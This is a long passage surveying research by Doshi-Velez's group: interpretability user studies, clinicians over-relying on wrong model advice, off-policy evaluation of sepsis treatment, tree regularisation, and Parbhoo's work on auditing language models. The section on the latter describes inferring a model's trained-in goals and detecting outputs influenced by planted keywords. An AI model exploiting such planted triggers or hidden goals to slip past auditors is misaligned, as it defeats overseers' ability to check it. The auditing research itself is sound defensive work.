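The comparison between chunks and rules is also less even than it appears in the table. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, the longer report on these experiments, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) say that participants needed every chunk to reach the right answer but could skip rules that did not apply. Some of the six seconds therefore comes from an extra step of reasoning, which might take just as long in another form.

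This human-grounded evaluation shows which rules lay people can follow quickly, but not how a doctor would cope. Experts already know many of the concepts that a lay person has to learn, so a chunk could take them much less time. The alien setting also removed the outside knowledge that an expert would use to spot a bad rule, such as the one about asthma. The researchers acknowledged that more than half of their recruits had failed to qualify, probably because the tasks were designed with experts in mind.

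An explanation can also be easy to read without being true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing models, equates the 2019 study's "human-interpretability" with readability and distinguishes it from faithfulness to the model. The distinction fits the study because Lage and his co-authors wrote the rules by hand, so the rules did not describe a trained model.

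### Letting people's response times choose the model

An earlier project dispensed with general rules about complexity. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used people's response times to select a model. They looked for the model $M$ that maximises

$$p(X\mid M)\,p(M)$$

where $p(X\mid M)$ measures how well the model fits the data $X$, and $p(M)$ expresses a preference among models before seeing the data. Researchers usually write that preference as a proxy, for instance by favouring small trees. Lage and his co-authors measured it by timing people as they predicted a model's output. A model scored higher the faster people were, on average over a sample of cases.

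Timing people on every model would have cost too much, so the procedure had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a pool of 500 decision trees for each data set, using a threshold to ensure that the trees were accurate enough.
2. They timed participants on one tree. A statistical model used the results to estimate response times for similar trees that nobody had tried, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.
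3. They chose the next tree by taking the estimated time minus the uncertainty and picking the lowest value. This favoured trees that looked fast or that they knew little about. They repeated the process for ten rounds.

Response times fell on both data sets they tested with people. On data about whether mushrooms are poisonous, the search ended with a tree that had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths. On census data about income, it ended with one that had the fewest features. So the preferred proxy differed between data sets, even though the task and the type of model were the same.

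The evidence for this from people is thin because it comes from one run per data set and a small group of machine learning researchers. Chance or the starting tree could explain some of the difference. Simulations without people give firmer evidence for a related point, that the tree ranked best by one proxy often ranked poorly by another. They also showed that measuring the right quantity on a few cases could work better than measuring the wrong one precisely.

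This makes the 2017 condition on proxies harder to meet. If the right proxy changes with the data, a human study that validates tree size on mushrooms does not justify using it on census records. Experts may also have different preferences, and Lage and colleagues cite a case in which doctors preferred longer trees. The researchers also tried the experiment on Mechanical Turk, but the participants varied too much for the method to be affordable. The researchers concluded that such studies should recruit the people who will use the model.

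Guo and colleagues judge explanations by how much they improve people's decisions, so they would want more than a change of participants. The 2018 method finds the tree that people can follow fastest, which may not be the tree that helps them most.

### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Ross's later work extended human testing to generative models, which turn a short list of numbers, called dimensions, into data such as an image. In a model that people can understand, one dimension might control an object's size and another its position. Researchers call such a model disentangled, and they have several scores for measuring disentanglement. The scores compare the dimensions with the true factors behind the data, so researchers can usually compute them only for artificial data, where they know those factors. As far as Ross and his co-authors knew, no one had compared the scores with how well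 people understood the models.

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave people a target image and a slider for each dimension of a model's representation. Moving a slider immediately changed a second image, which people tried to match to the target. Those who understood what the sliders did should have finished more often and faster. The researchers compared three models on two artificial data sets, one of simple shapes and one of lines combined with waves. The first model was an autoencoder, which learns to compress data and has a reputation for tangled dimensions. The second was a variational autoencoder, which adds a constraint that tends to separate them. The third used the true factors behind the data. Fifteen people from Mechanical Turk tried all three models on each data set.

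| Data | Model | DCI score | MIG score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| Shapes | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| Shapes | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Waves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Waves | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Waves | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% |

DCI and MIG, two common disentanglement scores with a maximum of 1, ranked the models in the same order as people's results did. However, the two variational autoencoders have the same DCI score, even though people found the one for shapes almost as hard as the plain autoencoder and the one for waves about as easy as the true factors. A likely reason, according to a participant who thought aloud during the task, is that two of the sliders for shapes moved the object diagonally, which was confusing. Even when a model had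 perfect scores, people failed about a fifth of the tasks.

The researchers also tried a more conventional quiz, in which people saw an image and guessed whether a hidden dimension was low, medium or high. In one version on the wave data, people answered 81% of questions correctly for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors, which is the wrong ranking. A human-grounded test can therefore mislead, because people could match pictures without understanding the model, which one participant called "blind trust".

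The slider task is most useful on real data, where there may be no true factors to compare with. On handwritten digits, people completed 38% of the tasks with the autoencoder and 73% with a model trained to put the digit's identity in a separate control. The real gap may be larger, because the analysis left out people who solved none of their seven tasks, and more of them had worked with the harder models.

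Ross and colleagues did not test whether understanding a model helps anyone do a job. They argued that performance on a later task has no explicit link to understanding, and that researchers often have to use a stand-in for that task as well. Guo and colleagues took nearly the opposite position four years later. The slider task is better suited to someone who wants to know what a model has learned, such as a scientist exploring data, than to someone who has to make a decision.

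### When clinicians get wrong advice

Doshi-Velez also co-authored *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), an experiment in which 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases, five without advice and twelve with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong on purpose. Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with an empty one (a statement that the advice was based on diagnostic codes), with four features of the patient's history, or with rules of thumb from experts.

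Five specialists had rated the possible drugs for each patient as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a clinician's score was the specialists' most common rating for the drug they chose. The clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it. The simulated model would have scored 0.667 alone. Correct advice raised the clinicians' average to 0.384, but the gain was not significant. Wrong advice lowered it significantly, to 0.299.

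None of the explanations protected the clinicians from wrong advice. They scored lowest, at 0.262, when the wrong advice came with features of the patient's history, and this was the only combination significantly below the unaided score. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that such explanations can make over-reliance worse, but their data support this only weakly. Clinicians given wrong advice with no explanation scored 0.298, and the confidence intervals of the two results overlap heavily, so the wrong advice itself may have caused most of the drop in score.

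The clinicians did not notice the effect on their own choices. Their confidence was about the same whether they received correct advice, wrong advice or none. They rated wrong advice as slightly less helpful, but the type of explanation did not significantly affect that rating, so asking experts whether they liked an explanation would not have revealed the problem.

Of these studies, only this study comes near the application-grounded level, because it tested real prescribers on a shortened version of their own task. However, it used written cases and simulated advice, and it labeled each recommendation with a different model's name, so clinicians could not learn how much to trust any one model. This matters because Berger and colleagues' 2026 reanalysis linked explanations to better results only in experiments that gave people feedback.

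The experiment also limits what designers should conclude from the 2019 study of decision sets, which measured how quickly lay people could process an explanation. A short list of features was easy for the clinicians to read, but it did not help them reject bad advice.

### Careers to 2026

Lage continued in this field at Colby College in Maine. He joined in the autumn of 2023 with plans to teach two courses on human-centered machine learning that include testing systems with users, according to Meader (2023), in *Fourteen Teachers-Scholars Join Colby's Faculty*. His stated research aims were to make predictions easier to understand and to give users formal ways to correct a model. The second aim resembles that of *Right for the Right Reasons*, which Lage did not co-write. In May 2026 he was an assistant professor of computer science, according to Colby College's *Isaac Lage* (2026). He takes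 part in ARIA, an institute for research on AI assistants that the US National Science Foundation is funding from 2025 to 2030, and in a project on Maine's forest economy. He also has a sabbatical fellowship at Colby's AI institute for 2026–27.

Ross left academic research on explanations. He finished at Harvard in June 2021. A publication list at NYU includes a comparison of machine learning methods for ocean models, on which Ross is first author. In June 2022 he joined Arcadia, an energy company in Washington, as a senior applied scientist, according to his CV, *Andrew Slavin Ross (he/him)*. He led development of a product that works out when a building should charge and discharge its battery, given its electricity prices, solar panels and consumption. The CV still listed the job as current in July 2025.

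## How did her students, teaching and service shape machine learning for medicine?

Doshi-Velez's group gave medical researchers practical ways to tell when hospital records cannot support a claim about a new way of treating patients. Omer Gottesman, one of her doctoral students, led much of that work. Sonali Parbhoo, who later joined the group, helped develop a method for training neural networks that a small decision tree can imitate, and has since turned to language models. Doshi-Velez also co-founded a conference and co-wrote guidance for researchers and doctors, but there is less evidence of their effects.

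### Judging a treatment policy from old records

A policy is a rule that chooses an action, such as a treatment, in each situation. Reinforcement learning can produce one from hospital records by searching for the choices that seem to lead to the best outcomes. Testing the policy on patients would be unethical without some evidence that it is safe, so researchers use off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how well another would do. In a hospital, the recorded policy is whatever the clinicians did.

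Simple comparisons of outcomes can mislead, because sicker patients receive more treatment and also die more often. Unless the records include how sick each patient was, a treatment that helps can look harmful. Statisticians call this confounding. No calculation on the records can prove that they include everything that influenced the doctors' decisions.

Even with perfect records, few patients will have received exactly the treatments that the new policy would have chosen. A common approach gives each patient's history an importance weight, which is larger when the new policy was more likely than the clinicians to produce that sequence of treatments:

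$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

$\hat V$ is the estimated value of the new policy, $N$ is the number of patients and $R_n$ is the outcome for patient $n$. For each decision $t$, $\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the new policy gives treatment $a_t$ to a patient in state $s_t$, and $\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the same probability for the clinicians.

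Suppose clinicians choose each of two treatments half the time, and the new policy always makes the same choice in the same situation. Each decision that matches the policy multiplies a patient's weight by 1/0.5, or 2, and a single mismatch makes the weight zero. Over ten decisions, a patient's history matches the policy with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Among 10,000 patients, about 10 will match, each with a weight of 1,024, and the rest contribute nothing.

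If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and 8 of 10 matching patients survive, the estimated survival rate is 8 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 82%. If 12 patients match and 11 survive, the estimate is an impossible 113%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$ lowers it to 92%, but this adds some bias, and the estimate still depends on 12 people. The problem shrinks if the policy stays close to current practice. If clinicians already made the policy's choice 90% of the time, about 3,500 of the 10,000 histories would match.

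### Warnings from sepsis records

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) showed how badly this can go with real data. Thirteen of the 19 authors were at Harvard, including Isaac Lage, and the others were at MIT and Imperial College London. They used the records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Every four hours, a policy had to choose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

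The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured options that doctors had rarely or never tried. The researchers learned each policy after sorting patients' measurements into 100 groups, and even the random starting point for the sorting affected the results. When they repeated it from different starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

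Very few patients had matching histories. Of the 3,855 patients set aside for testing, an average of 25 had a weight above zero. These patients were unusual because they stayed for about 15 hours on average, compared with 52 for the whole group. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

One of the standard estimators ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all others. The only patients whose treatment matched that policy were those whose doctors saw no need for either treatment, and they were at lower risk to begin with.

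As a simpler check, some researchers had plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended, and found that mortality was lowest where the two agreed. Gottesman and colleagues got a similar curve for their learned policy, but also for a policy of random treatment and a policy of no treatment. The curve appeared mostly because sicker patients get larger doses.

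To avoid these failures, they advise researchers to ask clinicians whether the data include everything that guides treatment, evaluate only actions that doctors have tried, and report how many patients an estimate depends on. They also recommend the more modest goal of building tools that help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". They want experts to inspect a policy and the data behind it when numerical results are not enough to judge whether it is sound. This applies the 2017 argument about incompleteness to treatment, but it also returns to relying on face validity, which Doshi-Velez and Kim had found too weak on its own.

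Gottesman, Johansson and five colleagues also wrote a shorter commentary for a medical audience, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (*Nature Medicine*, 2019). They wanted to speed up the use of patient records to improve care while staying aware of the risks. Later that year, the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) cited Gottesman's sepsis work to explain why evaluation from past records is fundamentally hard, and added that there was still little work on effective methods for it.

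### Showing experts the records that matter most

Gottesman's next project gave experts something specific to inspect. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) looked for the individual records on which an estimate depends. A transition is one step in a patient's history: the patient's condition, the treatment, the immediate result and the condition that followed. The influence of transition $j$ is the change in the estimate when the researchers remove it:

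$$I_j=\hat v_{-j}-\hat v$$

They flagged any transition that moved the estimate by more than 5%. Recalculating the estimate for every transition would take too long, so they derived formulas that give each transition's exact influence directly.

Their main experiments used an estimator that averages over similar situations, so whole histories do not need to match. One unusual record can still strongly affect the estimate if few others resemble it. They first tested the method on simulated cancer patients, for whom they could calculate the policy's true value.

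| Simulated records | What the method flagged | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data | Nothing | Under 1% |
| Too little data | A sequence that ended where no record showed the policy's next action | 38% |
| Some randomness in how patients responded | Several typical transitions | 8% |
| More randomness | Extreme outliers | 23% |

In the second case, the software can reject the estimate on its own. The third and fourth cases need an expert, who would recognise the flagged transitions as typical in one and as freak results in the other.

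The clinical test used data from intensive care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The method flagged six of 6,863 transitions, one of which changed the estimate by 29%. That transition showed a sharp, untreated drop in blood pressure in a patient who was alert and otherwise stable. An intensive care doctor judged that it was either a measurement error or a brief, unimportant dip. In another flagged transition, a patient deteriorated but treatment seemed to come one step late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected each record, the method no longer flagged it.

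This is a good use of an expert's time, since nobody could review thousands of transitions by hand. But the test did not measure whether the corrected estimate was closer to the truth, which nobody knows for real patients. The method is also better at finding a few bad records than a flaw they all share. If doctors routinely acted on something that the hospital never recorded, the estimate might be wrong even though no single record had much influence on it. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation can fail in ways their checks would miss.

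After his doctorate, Gottesman became a postdoctoral researcher at Brown University with Michael Littman and George Konidaris, who had earlier co-written work with Doshi-Velez. On his undated personal page, he describes moving towards theory and studying the geometry of value functions, which give the expected future reward from each situation, to improve learning algorithms. Before computer science, he was a physicist who studied subjects including how paper crumples.

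### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

Parbhoo began working with Doshi-Velez while at the University of Basel, and their early papers together were about choosing HIV treatments. She was third of six authors on *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017), which introduced tree regularisation. Mike Wu, the first author, was at Stanford.

Researchers had long trained decision trees to mimic a finished neural network, but the tree could be huge. Wu and his co-authors changed the network's training so that a small tree would do. Training minimises

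$$\lambda\,\Omega(W)+\sum_n \text{loss}(y_n,\hat y_n)$$

where the loss measures the error between the network's prediction $\hat y_n$ and the true answer $y_n$, $W$ stands for the network's weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty $\Omega$. To calculate the penalty, the software fits a decision tree to the network's own yes-or-no predictions and counts how many questions the tree asks about an average patient. That count does not change smoothly with the weights, so ordinary training cannot reduce it directly. The researchers therefore trained a second, smaller network to predict the count from the weights, and used its prediction as the penalty.

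They tested the method on 11,786 patients with sepsis and 53,236 with HIV. The table gives the improvement in AUC over networks with standard penalties when the trees imitating the networks were about equally long. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Prediction | Questions per patient | Gain in AUC |
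|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in sepsis, such as death or need for a ventilator | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Dangerously low immune cell count in HIV | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| Trouble taking HIV drugs as prescribed | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |

A sepsis specialist found the tree for ventilation sensible because it relied on measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital looked wrong because it gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk and others with organ failure a low one. The team therefore suspected that the data lacked an important variable. Doctors can use the method this way to find faults in a model, much as they could have caught the asthma rule in the pneumonia case.

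However, the tree only approximates the network. The two agreed on between 81% and 93% of test cases, depending on the outcome being predicted. Agreement was lowest for death in hospital, where a doctor who follows the tree would get a different answer from the network for about one patient in five.

The average number of questions is also a proxy for how easily people can follow the model. Wu and colleagues chose it because it counts the steps a person would take, but they did not time anyone taking them. They considered trees with up to 25 questions per patient small enough to work through by hand, which seems optimistic. Lage and colleagues' 2018 experiment suggested that the right proxy varies with the data, so this one may not suit every dataset.

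The later *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) addresses cases where no single small tree fits the network well. Its method divides the data into contexts that people can understand and encourages the network to resemble a small tree within each.

### Parbhoo's work on language models

Parbhoo received her doctorate from Basel in 2019 and was at Harvard by 2020. She then moved to Imperial College London, the affiliation on her 2025 papers. Her group there tries to identify the goals a language model has learned in training. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour.

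In the first of these papers, *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models to produce less toxic text. They compared the models' outputs from before and after training and inferred a scoring rule that would give the later ones higher scores. The inferred rules sorted toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy. But several rules did about equally well while giving quite different scores to the same sentences, so the researchers could not tell from behaviour alone which rule the training had instilled.

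*The Alignment Auditor* takes on that ambiguity. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a probability distribution over possible scoring rules instead of picking one. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the difference between two texts after an encoder has turned each into a list of numbers, and let $\theta$ be the weights of the scoring rule. The probability that the trained model's text $o^+$ is preferable to the original model's text $o^-$ is

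$$P(o^+\succ o^-)=\sigma(\alpha\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability and $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. Rules that explain the observed pairs well become more probable. The researchers added the data in five rounds and checked whether the range of plausible rules narrowed.

The inferred rule picked the right text in 75% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. The researchers also retrained the smaller model using the inferred rule as its reward. With the rule from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rules from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as with the original reward.

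The uncertainty estimates also helped detect outputs affected by irrelevant keywords that the researchers had planted in some prompts. Uncertainty about the score separated these outputs from clean ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with less than 0.6 for an ordinary toxicity score.

However, a narrower range of rules is not necessarily more accurate. Adding data in five rounds produced a far narrower range than a single round, but accuracy was about the same (75% against 76%). In an exact calculation, splitting the same data into rounds would not change the result, so the extra certainty must come from using more data or from the researchers' approximation.

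*Learning from Failures*, by Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), gives extra weight to pairs that the inferred rule gets wrong or scores almost equally. Models retrained with the resulting rule produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard methods and 4% for the true reward. The paper's text says that the version that needs no labels came closest to the true reward, but in the paper's own table that version scored 0.82 or 0.85 on a distance measure where lower is better, while the standard methods scored about 0.7. Only the versions that used known labels did better than the standard methods on this measure.

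In all three papers, the researchers tried to recover a goal they had trained into the model themselves, usually lower toxicity. This is a sensible first test because they knew the right answer, but it does not yet show that an auditor could discover an unknown goal in a much larger commercial model.

The work resembles earlier research in Doshi-Velez's group, which used inverse reinforcement learning to infer clinicians' goals in treating low blood pressure. But none of the three papers cites the group's clinical work, so they do not show that the later work grew out of the earlier research.

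### The conference, the guidance and the teaching

In 2016 Doshi-Velez co-founded the Machine Learning for Healthcare conference, which publishes peer-reviewed papers, and she became president of its board. She describes the conference in her CV as the centre of the field. The tree regularisation paper used sepsis data prepared by researchers who had presented their work at the 2017 conference, which is a small sign of the conference's usefulness.

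She was also one of 13 authors of *Do no harm* (Wiens, Saria and colleagues, 2019), a guide to bringing machine learning into patient care. They argue that a project needs doctors and others with a stake in it at every stage, from formulating the problem to putting the system into wide use. One of their examples is a model that predicts death accurately because it has learned to recognise end-of-life care, so it mostly detects a decision that doctors have already made. The University of Toronto's *Framework stresses responsible machine learning* identifies Anna Goldenberg as the senior author and reports her complaint that most systems were being developed away from the clinics they would affect.

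Doshi-Velez and the psychiatrist Roy Perlis wrote "Evaluating Machine Learning Articles", a three-page guide in the medical journal *JAMA* for doctors who have to decide whether to believe a published machine learning result. Its audience differs from that of the 2017 framework.

Doshi-Velez has taught courses at Harvard on machine learning and on reinforcement learning for health care. She won two Harvard mentoring awards in 2019, one of them from the graduate student council. By about 2021 she had published with 15 undergraduates. Since 2008 she has also helped run the Women in Machine Learning workshop, which gives women in the field technical feedback and contacts. She co-founded its executive board, served as president and managed its grants from the National Science Foundation.

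### Other alumni

Michael Hughes was at Harvard when he co-wrote both *Right for the Right Reasons* and the tree regularisation paper. He later led a 2020 study, with Doshi-Velez, Ross and others, of a model that predicts whether patients will remain stable on an antidepressant.

Anna Trella, whom Doshi-Velez advised jointly with the statistician Susan Murphy, worked on algorithms that learn while people use them. In a mobile health app, such an algorithm can try different actions and observe the results, so researchers do not have to rely on matching old records. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives guidelines for checking before launch that an algorithm can learn and run reliably in real time, even though nobody has an accurate model of how users will behave.

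Trella then helped put such an algorithm into a clinical trial, Oralytics, which finished in July 2024. The team's later analysis indicated that the algorithm had learned which of two actions worked better in certain situations. She completed her doctorate in May 2025 and joined Amazon the next month as an applied scientist working on recommendations.
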